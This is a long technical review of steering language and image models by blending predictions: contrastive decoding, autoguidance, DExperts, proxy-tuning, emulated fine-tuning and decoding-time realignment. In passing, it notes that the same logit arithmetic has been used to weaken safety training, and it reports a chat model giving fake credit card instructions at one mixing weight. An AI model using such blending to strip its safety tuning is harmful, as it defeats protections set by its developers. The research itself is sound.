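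Chang and colleagues also fitted the curves directly at each token, without fine-tuning the amateur. If levelling-off curves were the whole explanation, this should have worked too, but it scored 8.25 on CommonsenseQA, barely better than the strong model, and 2.28 on LAMBADA, slightly worse. Fine-tuning may smooth out noise in the individual curves, or it may help for some other reason. Chang and colleagues are also unsure whether such curves fit models that have had instruction or preference training.

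### A controlled test with images

Nobody can list all the errors of a large language model and check whether a smaller one shares them. Karras and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately creating errors in image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, predicting the clean image at each one. The usual way to improve the result, classifier-free guidance, pushes the prediction for a requested label away from the same model's prediction without the label. This makes images match the label better and look better, but the two effects are hard to adjust separately. Autoguidance keeps the label in both predictions and pushes away from the prediction of a smaller or less trained copy, which leaves only the difference in quality. It also works without labels, where it improved the FID score from 11.67 to 3.86.

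Karras and colleagues also ran the experiment with noise instead of randomly switched-off signals, and extrapolation again undid the damage. They raised the noise in the input by 10% for one copy of a good model and by 20% for another. The copies scored 3.96 and 9.73, and extrapolating at w = 2 gave 2.56, exactly the undamaged model's score. When one copy was damaged by noise and the other by switched-off signals, extrapolation gave no gain, whichever kind of damage the weaker copy had.

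A reference therefore has to be worse than the main model in the same ways that the main model is flawed. In this experiment the errors matched by design, so it cannot show that a small model's natural errors match a large one's. Two failures in the same work suggest that the match is easily lost. Damaging a copy of a healthy model did not produce a useful reference, and neither did rounding a model's weights more coarsely, even when the main model's weights had already been rounded to save computation.

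Backour and colleagues tested whether the two models' errors cancel. If they do, guidance should make each prediction of the clean image more accurate. For most of the models and guidance methods they tried, predictions were most accurate when w was 1 or lower. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at its published setting of w = 4.5, guidance improved the images but increased the prediction error at every step, by up to four times. In their account, each model's prediction differs from the ideal one by a random error, and enlarging the difference between the two models' errors restores the variation that averaged predictions lack. Choosing w only to match the variance of the predictions to that of real images gives w = 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, close to the 7.5 its developers had chosen by hand.

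That is strong evidence that simple cancellation doesn't explain image guidance at high w. It challenges the crossed-damage result less, because both accounts require the two models' errors to have a similar pattern. The accounts differ on whether extrapolation cancels those errors or uses them.

### Doing without the second model

Training and storing a separate reference model is inconvenient, so several later methods derive one from the strong model itself. *In-situ Autoguidance* (Gu and Hou, 2025) describes the simplest, which runs the model a second time with 10% of its internal signals switched off and pushes away from that prediction. This did not work. The FID was 2.57, against 2.56 without guidance, and a second measure of image quality worsened from 68.6 to 90.1, although Gu and Hou call the result a powerful baseline. Karras and colleagues' attempts to use damaged copies of the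 strong model also failed.

References that get some training of their own are more promising. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) adds an output layer partway through the network, trains it along with the rest, and pushes the final prediction away from the intermediate one. *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) leaves a finished model unchanged and trains only a small adapter on images the model generated.

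*Neon* (2025) applies the idea to weights. It briefly trains a copy of the model on the model's own images, which makes the copy worse, and then moves the original's weights further away from the copy's. According to its theorem, this helps if sampling favours outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, because training on those images moves the copy in the wrong direction. If sampling favours unlikely outputs instead, the method does harm, and ordinary training on the samples would improve the model.

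Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the extrapolation during training in *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers*. They compare the network's predictions with and without its own compressed summary of the image, and shift the training target further in the direction of the difference. The finished model runs without a separate reference.

Part of the difference between a strong and a weak model's predictions is unrelated to errors. According to *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), 50% to 60% of the size of this difference only rescales the strong model's prediction, without changing its direction. When w is above about 2, this rescaling produces over-saturated colours.

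### What makes a useful amateur for text

Some language models also work by diffusion, refining all the tokens of a passage together. Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, trained two of these and tried to guide each with its own earlier checkpoints. Early in training, the models kept repeating the same phrases. Their text then quickly became much more varied, and after that it slowly improved. Only checkpoints from before the rise in variety worked as references. Every later one made the output collapse, even though it was more like the finished model.

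For comparison, an image model trained for 100,000 steps can use its own checkpoint from step 30,000. In these text models, that point comes well after the rise. The successful references had one severe fault, repetition, and pushing away from them presumably reduced the milder repetition in the finished model. Contrastive decoding was first designed to fix repetition.

Dilip and colleagues had more success with a small network that makes a crude prediction from the strong model's internal state at an early layer. This lowered perplexity from 38 to 23 at the same level of variety. A separately trained one-layer model barely helped, while the small network attached after the first layer did much better. Weakness alone doesn't explain that difference, so sharing the strong model's internal state seems to matter.

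For ordinary language models, *PruneCD* measures entropy and also counts how many of the amateur's 25 most likely tokens are among the full model's top 25. On 1,000 trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the average overlap was 0.43 tokens for the middle-layer prediction and 15.5 for the copy with middle layers removed. That copy's entropy, 2.27, was also much closer to the full model's. To choose which layers to remove, the method deletes one layer at a time and picks those whose deletion most reduces the score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

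The results are uneven.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Alone | Middle-layer reference | Pruned reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 38.6 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| School mathematics | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

The mathematics gain is the most convincing, because the layers were chosen on a different kind of test. The gains on trivia are tiny. The largest gain, from 37 to 79 on TruthfulQA's open-ended questions, is weak evidence that the model became more truthful. The model is instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, and that reply alone gets full marks for truth and none for information. With the pruned reference, the model often adds a reason for its uncertainty, which earns marks for information too.

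### Does contrast reduce hallucination?

Models that describe images often mention objects that are not there. Several popular remedies also run the same model on a corrupted input, which is expected to make it hallucinate more, and subtract the result at w = 2. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions. One adds noise to the image, one adds a misleading instruction, and one keeps only the least informative parts of the image.

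LLaVA 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, first answered 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture. It answered "yes" wrongly about 260 times and correctly about 3,450 times. A correction that targets hallucination should push the wrong answers away from "yes" more than the correct ones. With the noisy image, a random wrong "yes" got a stronger push than a random correct one 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The other two versions reached 64% and 69%.

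The direction was a bigger problem. Subtracting the noisy-image prediction pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". The model was less likely to answer "yes" when the image was noisy, so the reference had less of the fault than the strong model, and extrapolating away from it made the fault worse. Moving towards the reference would not have been much better, because the right answers shifted by 3.60 in log-odds, almost the same as the 3.32 for the wrong ones. Bendre and colleagues attribute this to information that the two runs share. Even with a noisy image, the model's internal state still shows fairly well whether the object is present, and subtraction cancels most of that information.

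Two checks support the negative result. The same measurement gave 88% for an artificial correction designed to be selective, so it could have detected a real effect. Adding one fixed number to the log-odds of "yes" on every question, which uses no information about any image, raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, better than any of the three methods.

In the captioning test, Bendre and colleagues tested the subtraction separately from the mask that comes with it. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an absent object.

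| Method | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with the least informative parts | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Mask only, no contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Most likely token | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

In five of the six comparisons, the mask alone did better than the mask with contrast. The mask removes unlikely tokens, which brings sampling closer to always choosing the most likely token, the method that had the fewest hallucinations throughout. Replacing the noisy-image contrast with random numbers of similar size also lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate, from 57.2% to 51.4%.

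Bendre and colleagues also report that the contrast had raised the scores of most absent objects that ended up in the captions. This count is biased, because raising a token's score makes it more likely to appear. They also give a fairer count, which covers the ten leading candidates at each step. There, the scores of most real objects and most absent ones moved in the same direction in seven of nine combinations of model and method. The one clear exception was LLaVA with the least informative image parts, which is also the only case in the table where contrast beat the mask alone.

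The study examined the internal workings of only one model, and its references came from corrupted inputs, not weaker models. A change in how confidently a model picks tokens also doesn't explain O'Brien and Lewis's mathematics results well. With the same mask throughout, a fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered the score while an early checkpoint of that size raised it, so the amateur's particular errors did matter there.

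## How can two small models steer a large one?

Contrastive decoding depends on finding a weaker model that already has the strong model's fault in a worse form. A developer with examples of the fault can make one, by fine-tuning a small model on them. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, did this with toxic text, and also fine-tuned a second small model on clean text. At every token, their method shifts the strong model's logits by the difference between the two small models' logits:

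$$z=z_{\text{strong}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{expert}}-z_{\text{anti}})$$

Here the clean model is the expert, the toxic one is the anti-expert, and α sets the strength of the steering. A token becomes more likely if the clean model gives it a higher probability than the toxic model does. Where the small models agree, their difference is zero and the strong model's prediction does not change. The small models can be much less capable than the strong model because the weaknesses they share cancel out.

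A single w generally can't describe a blend of three models, because the blend doesn't lie on a line through two of them. But if the strong model also serves as the expert, the formula reduces to O'Brien and Lewis's version of contrastive decoding, with w = 1 + α.

### Steering away from toxic text

Liu, Sap and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They trained one small model on about 160,000 online comments that raters had marked as toxic, and the other on 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked as toxic. As in contrastive decoding, a filter first removed unlikely tokens. With α = 2, they sampled 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and counted how many prompts led to at least one toxic continuation.

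| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Clean expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Anti-expert only (w = 3) | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| Both, 774 million parameters each | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| Both, 124 million parameters each | 0.118 | 38.2 |

Subtracting the toxic model accounts for most of the reduction in toxicity, but doing only that doubles the perplexity. The toxic model's text is more toxic than GPT-2's and also reads more like online comments, so subtracting the model pushes the output away from both traits. The clean expert also learned from comments, so adding it cancels most of the push away from comment style and leaves the push away from toxicity.

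Using only an anti-expert also gives the large model little guidance about what to write instead. In a second experiment, Liu, Sap and colleagues tried to get positive continuations from prompts that GPT-2 always continued in a negative tone. With only a negative anti-expert, 4% of the continuations were positive, compared with 36% when they added a positive expert and used a somewhat higher α.

Even with both small models, perplexity rose by about 27%, but human raters found the steered text as fluent as GPT-2's. They judged it less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. This difference is much smaller than the one in the table, partly because the raters compared single continuations, while the table counts the worst of 25. The automatic classifier used for the table is also unreliable and tends to overrate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups.

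The method needs little data. Small models trained on about 650 comments each lowered toxicity about as much as the best earlier method, and the training took three minutes on one graphics processor.

### Proxy-tuning

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula with α = 1 to imitate fine-tuning. The anti-expert is a small model before fine-tuning, and the expert is the same model afterwards. Proxy-tuning adds the difference between their logits to the logits of a large model that has had no such tuning. The result would match the fine-tuned large model exactly if tuning shifted the logits of both sizes by the same amounts.

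The researchers tested this on Meta's Llama 2 models. They steered the untuned 70-billion-parameter model with two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one from before chat training and one from after. All figures are percentages, and higher is better except for toxicity.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat | 70B steered | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
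| Toxic continuations | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| School mathematics | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |

On average, steering closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its chat version. The untuned model is easy to beat, because it often doesn't try to answer the question. The 7B chat model is a harder baseline, and anyone using the method already has it. Steering closed 70% of the gap between the 7B and 70B chat models on open-ended instructions, 31% on mathematics and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. In the toxicity test, which asks the model to continue a list of hateful statements, neither the steered model nor the 7B chat model ever did so.

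On the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, the steered model surprisingly beat the directly tuned one. Its answers were true 92.3% of the time, against 85.8%, and were informative almost as often. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage a model's knowledge by changing its weights, which steering leaves unchanged. But the directly tuned model scored 9 points higher on the multiple-choice version, which also tests knowledge. A change in the style of the answers may explain more of the difference. In the 13B model, the tokens that steering promoted most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". Raising α made answers steadily more truthful, but informativeness peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering makes the model decline more questions.

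The small models can also steer a model whose weights are private, if its owner reveals enough of its predictions. OpenAI revealed GPT-3.5's probabilities for only five tokens at a time, which was enough for multiple-choice questions. Liu, Han and colleagues trained a 7B model on recent news and used it to raise GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about current events from 54.2% to 56.5%. The small model itself scored only 37.2%. The test favoured the method, however, because they had chosen the news articles by searching for the test questions.

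### Which behaviours carry over?

Steering worked less well for programming. Liu, Han and colleagues used Code Llama 7B, a version of Llama 2 7B with extra training on code, as the expert. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Strong model and test | Untuned | 7B code expert | Steered | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, CodexEval | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 |
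| 13B, DS-1000 | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 |
| 70B, CodexEval | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| 70B, DS-1000 | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

In three of the four rows, running the small expert alone would have been both cheaper and better. Regrouping the formula suggests why:

$$z=z_{\text{expert}}+(z_{\text{strong}}-z_{\text{anti}})$$

The bracketed term is the contrast between a large and a small model with only general training, much as in contrastive decoding. Proxy-tuning can therefore be seen as adding the benefits of larger-scale general training to a small tuned model. For a chat model, those benefits include a great deal of knowledge. Code Llama is already specialised for code, and Liu, Han and colleagues think larger-scale general training would add little to it.

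Their experiments with narrower tuning fit this explanation. A 7B model fine-tuned on trivia questions scored 55.8%. Using it to steer the 70B model gave 62.7%, close to the 63.1% of a 70B model with the same fine-tuning. On school mathematics, the fine-tuned 7B model scored 40.6%, the steered 70B model 53.9% and the fine-tuned 70B model 67.9%, so steering closed only about half of the gap between the two fine-tuned models. Trivia tuning mostly teaches a model to give a short answer in the right form, and the large model has already learned many of the answers. In mathematics, the larger model seems to improve more from the same training, and the difference between two small models cannot include that extra improvement.

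Style and format therefore transfer well across sizes. In the mathematics training data, four hash symbols come before each final answer, and the steered models reproduced this format more than 99.7% of the time, although they were never trained on that data. Refusing to continue hateful text probably transfers for a similar reason, since a small model is about as good as a large one at recognising when to refuse.

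Measurements on single tokens also suggest that the small models influence how the large one approaches a problem more than what it calculates. In the experiment with chat models, steering changed the 13B model's most likely next token at only 13.5% of positions on mathematics problems. Steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, but by only 0.056 on the right, where it gives the result.

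### Separating two kinds of scale

In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived the same formula from a theory that treats the logit difference as a reward. They used it to study what a model gains from being large during general training (pretraining) and what it gains from being large during fine-tuning.

Mitchell and colleagues use the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born as one example. The probabilities below are invented, but they follow the pattern the researchers describe.

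| | Paris (correct) | Another city | 1955 (his birth year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large untuned | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Small untuned | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Small tuned | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Blend | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The large model can identify the right city but tends to answer with the year. Tuning has made the small model favour places as answers, though it can't identify the right one. Tuning nearly doubled the small model's probability for each city and divided its probability for the year by 25. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the same factors and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the last row.

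Mitchell and colleagues call this up-scaling. They also tried down-scaling, the reverse, which adds the effect of tuning a large model to a small untuned one. Down-scaling doesn't save money, since it requires running the large tuned model, but it isolates the effect of scale in tuning. They compared both blends with ordinary small and large chat models from three families, on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions about science, history and similar subjects. GPT-4 graded the answers.

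Larger-scale pretraining mainly made answers more accurate, and larger-scale tuning mainly made them more helpful. Up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small chat model and a large one. This agrees with the trivia result, where the large model could use its knowledge once the small models supplied the form of the answer.

It is less clear how far to trust the grading. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on whether an answer contained a factual error only 61% of the time. When Mitchell and colleagues carefully checked 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77% of them. The formula is also an approximation here, because the theory concerns whole answers and the software applies the formula one token at a time.

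Steering can combine several kinds of tuning. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then added a weighted average of the two shifts to an untuned model. They could trade helpfulness smoothly against harmlessness by changing the weights in the average, without retraining. Using a 70B untuned model instead of a 7B one could make the blend more helpful at the same level of harm.

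### Reasoning models

All these experiments used models that answered fairly directly. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long solutions, checking their work and trying other approaches as they go. Training a large model this way is expensive, so several groups tried training a small one and transferring the result to the large one.

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, first checked how much reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of tokens. They took solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after this training and fed them token by token to the same model as it was before the training. At about 95% of positions, the earlier model's first choice was the token in the solution. Many of the exceptions were words that begin a check or a new approach, such as "instead". If the training mostly affects when a model uses such words, a small model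 might be able to supply them.

They then steered the untuned 32B model with pairs of smaller models. The table shows accuracy on two sets of competition problems, with AIME the harder of the two.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 32B untuned | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Steered by a 1.5B pair | 73.7 | 12.5 |
| Steered by a 7B pair | 79.0 | 16.4 |
| Steered by a 14B pair | 80.7 | 18.3 |
| 32B with reinforcement learning | 81.3 | 27.6 |

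On MATH500, the 14B pair recovered 95% of the gain from training the large model directly. But the trained 14B model alone scored 78.2%, so adding the 32B model raised the score by only 2.5 points. On AIME, the pair recovered 62% of the gain, which suggests that harder problems depend more on training the large model itself. The 1.5B pair may be somewhat better than its scores here indicate, because Ouyang and colleagues gave it a different prompt from the one used in its training.

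An expert much smaller than the model it steers can still help. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered an untuned 32B Qwen model with a 1.5B model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Averaged over six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the large model scored 35.0% alone, the small one 33.1% and the blend 42.5%. A 32B model trained directly on R1's solutions scored 60.2%, so steering achieved 30% of the gain from direct training.

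The blend started to backtrack and check its work, which the 32B model almost never did alone. Extra length doesn't explain the gain, because when Zhang and colleagues made a chat-tuned version of the model continue by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, it often just repeated its conclusion. The blend also failed in new ways, such as finding contradictions that weren't there. The same arithmetic can transfer undesirable behaviour too, and Zhang and colleagues note that others have used it to weaken safety training.

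The expert's training method seems to matter as well as its ability. In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) used two methods to fine-tune a 2B model that reads images, both on questions about where objects are. Imitating worked examples brought it to 61.0%, and reinforcement learning to 58.4%. Yet the version trained by reinforcement learning raised a 7B model from 62.7% to 66.3% when used to guide it, while the imitation-trained version left it almost unchanged at 62.5%. Imitation can't be the whole problem, because Zhang and colleagues' expert also learned by imitation. But it imitated long solutions, so perhaps what transfers is a way of working through a problem.

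Results with larger models were mixed. One 7B expert raised a 32B model's score on a visual mathematics test from 38.4% to 40.8% but lowered a 72B model's score on the same test from 38.1% to 36.2%. Xiao and colleagues found no significant gain on MMMU, a test that relies more on knowledge and on which the experts themselves had barely improved.

Running three models adds less time than one might expect. Proxy-tuning took about 1.5 times as long as a directly tuned 70B model when the three models ran one after another. Xiao and colleagues ran them in parallel and finished a test in 501 seconds, compared with 451 for a directly tuned 32B model. Mitchell and colleagues used speculative decoding, with the small chat model writing drafts, to generate 15.1 tokens per second from an up-scaled 70B model, compared with 6.1 without drafts and 9.3 for the ordinary 70B chat model.

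### Models with different vocabularies

Adding logits makes sense only if the models have the same vocabulary. If one model treats "hypothesis" as a single token and another splits it in two, there are no matching scores to add. This usually limits steering to models from one family. Zhang and colleagues worked around this by matching each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. Their Qwen expert improved three models from other families on MATH500, one of them by 25.9 points. The matching is approximate, since the closest spelling may belong to a different word.

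Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoid matching tokens at all. Computers store text as bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. There are only 256 possible bytes, and they are the same for every model. The method converts each model's token predictions into predictions of the next byte:

1. List the token sequences that spell out the text so far, allowing only the last token to run past its end.
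2. Discard any sequence that the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would never produce.
3. Compute the probability of each remaining sequence.
4. Add up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with the same byte, and divide by the total.

After the text "hypot", for example, a sequence ending in "hypothesis" counts towards the letter h, and one ending in "hypotenuse" counts towards e. The second step makes this practical. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, but the tokenizer would produce very few of them, and those few differ only near the end. To complete a 100-character passage, the model had to process only 0.72 extra tokens on average. Generating text this way is still slow, because the method produces one character at a time and an English token averages about 4.5 characters.

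Once all three models predict bytes, the steering formula works as before. Hayase and colleagues steered Meta's untuned Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of a 1B OLMo 2 model, one from before instruction training and one from after.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B untuned | OLMo 2 1B tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

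The blended model scored more than 20 points higher than either parent model on each test. On MMLU, where each question has four options, the untuned model scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. It had to write out its reasoning before answering, with no examples to follow, and much of the gain from blending probably comes from steering it to do that and then state an answer.

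## Is shifting log-probabilities equivalent to retraining?

Shifting log-probabilities is nearly equivalent to retraining for one common kind of training, which developers often use to finish a chat model. It rewards good answers and penalises any drift from the starting model. If training finds the best possible trade-off between the two, blending the trained and starting models' probabilities for whole answers gives exactly the model that a different penalty would have produced. Decoding software blends one token at a time, which only approximates that model.

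### The closed form

Training of this kind starts from a reference model, usually one that has already learned to imitate good answers. A reward r(y) scores each complete answer y. The reward often comes from a separate network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Training then looks for the distribution p that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

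The first term is the average reward, and β is the price of moving away from the reference. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give only the highest-scoring answer every time, even if it scored well because of a flaw in the reward. With the penalty, the best distribution is

$$p^{*}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange:

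$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p^{*}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(p‖p\*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p = p\*, so p\* maximizes the objective.

In the rearranged equation, the log-ratio of the tuned model to the untuned one, multiplied by β, equals the reward plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Anyone with both models can therefore compare the rewards of two answers to that prompt without seeing the reward function. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular training method, uses this to skip the separate reward network. It adjusts the model until the log-ratio is higher for the answers people preferred.

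The equation also holds for a model trained in some other way, because any tuned model is optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratio. This justifies proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning, which use the log-ratio of a small pair of models. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) used such a log-ratio for training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 chat model until its own log-ratio was close to a fixed multiple of a 1.5-billion-parameter pair's. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 39.7% to 49.6%.

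### Changing the penalty afterwards

Suppose a developer trained with penalty β and now wishes it had been β/w. The best distribution would then be proportional to p_ref(y) e^(wr(y)/β). Since e^(r(y)/β) is proportional to p_strong(y)/p_ref(y), this becomes

$$p_w(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{w}=p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-w}\,p_{\text{strong}}(y)^{w}$$

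This is the geometric mixture again, applied to whole answers. Setting w = 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the penalty, and setting w = 2 is equivalent to halving it. Extrapolating (w > 1) therefore gives the model that training would have found with the same reward and a weaker penalty on drift.

### What token-by-token blending loses

Suppose every answer has two tokens. The first is A or B, and each has two possible continuations. The reference gives each of the four answers a probability of 0.25. One answer that starts with A earns a reward of 2, and the other three earn 0. With β = 1, training multiplies the rewarded answer's probability by e² ≈ 7.39 before rescaling. The trained model then produces A first with probability 8.39/10.39 ≈ 0.8075, and after A it produces the rewarded continuation 88% of the time.

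Halving the penalty makes the multiplier e⁴ ≈ 54.6, so the exact probability of A is 55.6/57.6 ≈ 0.965. Blending token by token at w = 2 squares the trained model's probability for each first token and divides by the reference's. This gives 0.8075²/0.5 ≈ 1.304 for A and 0.1925²/0.5 ≈ 0.074 for B, or 0.946 and 0.054 after rescaling to sum to 1. The blended probability of starting with B, which can never earn the reward, is about 55% higher than the exact value of 0.035.

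| Mixing weight | Probability of A, exact | Probability of A, token by token |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.672 |
| w = 1 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| w = 2 | 0.965 | 0.946 |
| w = 5 | 0.9999 | 0.9992 |

The error arises because the value of starting with A depends on what comes next. With the halved penalty, the model would follow A with the rewarded continuation 98% of the time instead of 88%, which makes A a better start. Token-by-token blending only scales up the old preference for A. Below w = 1 the error reverses, because the blend follows A with the rewarded continuation less often than the trained model did.

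*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. For a single token, β times the log-ratio equals the immediate reward plus the change in V, the expected value of the rest of the answer. V is β times the logarithm of the average of e^(future reward/β) under the reference model, so it changes with β. In the example, V after A is 1.43 when β = 1 and 1.66 when β = 0.5, but the blend at w = 2 still uses 1.43.

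The same error affects the normalisation. The exact blend divides every answer's score by one number, while token-by-token blending divides at each step by a number that depends on the text so far. The two methods agree only if the product of those numbers is the same for every answer. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for the simpler case of raising one model's probabilities to a power. When w is above 1, the divisor is larger where the two models disagree more. Token-by-token blending therefore gives too little probability to openings that lead to points of strong disagreement, which are often where training made the most difference.

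The token-by-token approximation can even reverse a preference. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) also studies raising one model's probabilities to a power, which amounts to blending the model with a uniform reference if all texts have the same length. In the paper's example, first token A has a single good continuation, which gives a text with probability 0.40, while first token B leads to two texts with probability 0.25 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favours A, by 0.16 to 0.125, but squaring token by token favours B, by 0.25 to 0.16.

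### The price of an exact blend

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues derived the missing correction for the one-model case in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026). With two models, the same reasoning gives a factor for each candidate token. This factor is the average of (p_strong/p_ref)^(w−1) over many completions that the strong model writes after that token. In the example at w = 2, the factor is 1.58 for A and 1 for B, and multiplying by these factors brings the probability of A back to 0.965.

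Computing this factor exactly would require summing over every possible completion. Estimating it requires writing several completions for each candidate at every step, so five candidates with eight completions each would take 40 extra completions to choose one token. Ji and colleagues reduce the work by considering only the most likely candidates and, if necessary, cutting the completions short. They also use a statistical correction that makes the estimate's bias shrink with the square of the number of completions rather than with the number itself.

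Karan and Du instead repeatedly rewrite a text from a random point, comparing probabilities to decide whether to keep each new version. Ji and colleagues estimate that this takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on mathematics problems. A third option is to train a network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, as in *controlled decoding*, which *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025) describes. This brings back some of the training that blending was meant to avoid.

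Another correction, which needs less compute, is to generate several answers in parallel, weight each one to make up for the token-level error, and copy the promising ones. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses it to sharpen a single model, and Chan and colleagues use it to blend two. It is unclear how much such corrections help. In Chan and colleagues' tests of geometric mixtures, a closer match to the exact blend mostly went with higher accuracy. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), which multiplies a model's predictions of the answer across several lines of reasoning, found that a similar correction mostly changed the wording rather than task performance.

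### Decoding-time realignment

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, tested whether blending can replace retraining. Choosing β normally means training several models and comparing them. Their method trains one model, usually with β = 0.1, and blends its logits with those of the model from before reward training, using a coefficient λ that is the same as w. They compared the blends with new models trained at other values of β.

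In the first test, a small summariser earned a reward of 0 for any summary of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for anything else. The blends earned about as much reward as the retrained models, and their summaries had similar lengths. The second test, which was closer to real use, involved summarising Reddit posts with a reward learned from human preferences. Liu, Guo and colleagues tried values of w from 0.5 to 10 and had PaLM 2, a large Google model, judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The blends and the retrained models had similar win rates, even above w = 1, and both sets of results suggested that the original penalty was too strong.

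The gap was larger on another measure, which is how often a model gives a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. The blends stayed close to the retrained models at low w but moved away from them as w rose. The token-level error probably explains part of the difference, but retrained models don't reach the exact optimum either, so the gap doesn't measure that error alone.

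Liu, Guo and colleagues also tried the method on hallucination. PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments for and against a policy into prose without adding any of its own. The reference model was more prone to adding arguments, so the blend had to move away from the reference model. In an example about student debt, the blend at w = 0.011 added a claim about low-income borrowers. At w = 2 it kept to the given arguments. At w = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters. They present this as an illustration and give no hallucination rates, so it is weak evidence about how much the method helps.

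They give a similar example with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Asked how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at w = 0 and a warning at w = 1. At w = 10 it still gave a warning, but some of the words ran together.

Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using blends to find a promising β and then retraining only at that value, which avoids running two models at every token. With Zephyr, the blends suggested that w = 0.5 would lose little conversational quality, so they retrained the model with the penalty doubled. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of its ability in mathematics.

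### Larger steps and newer models

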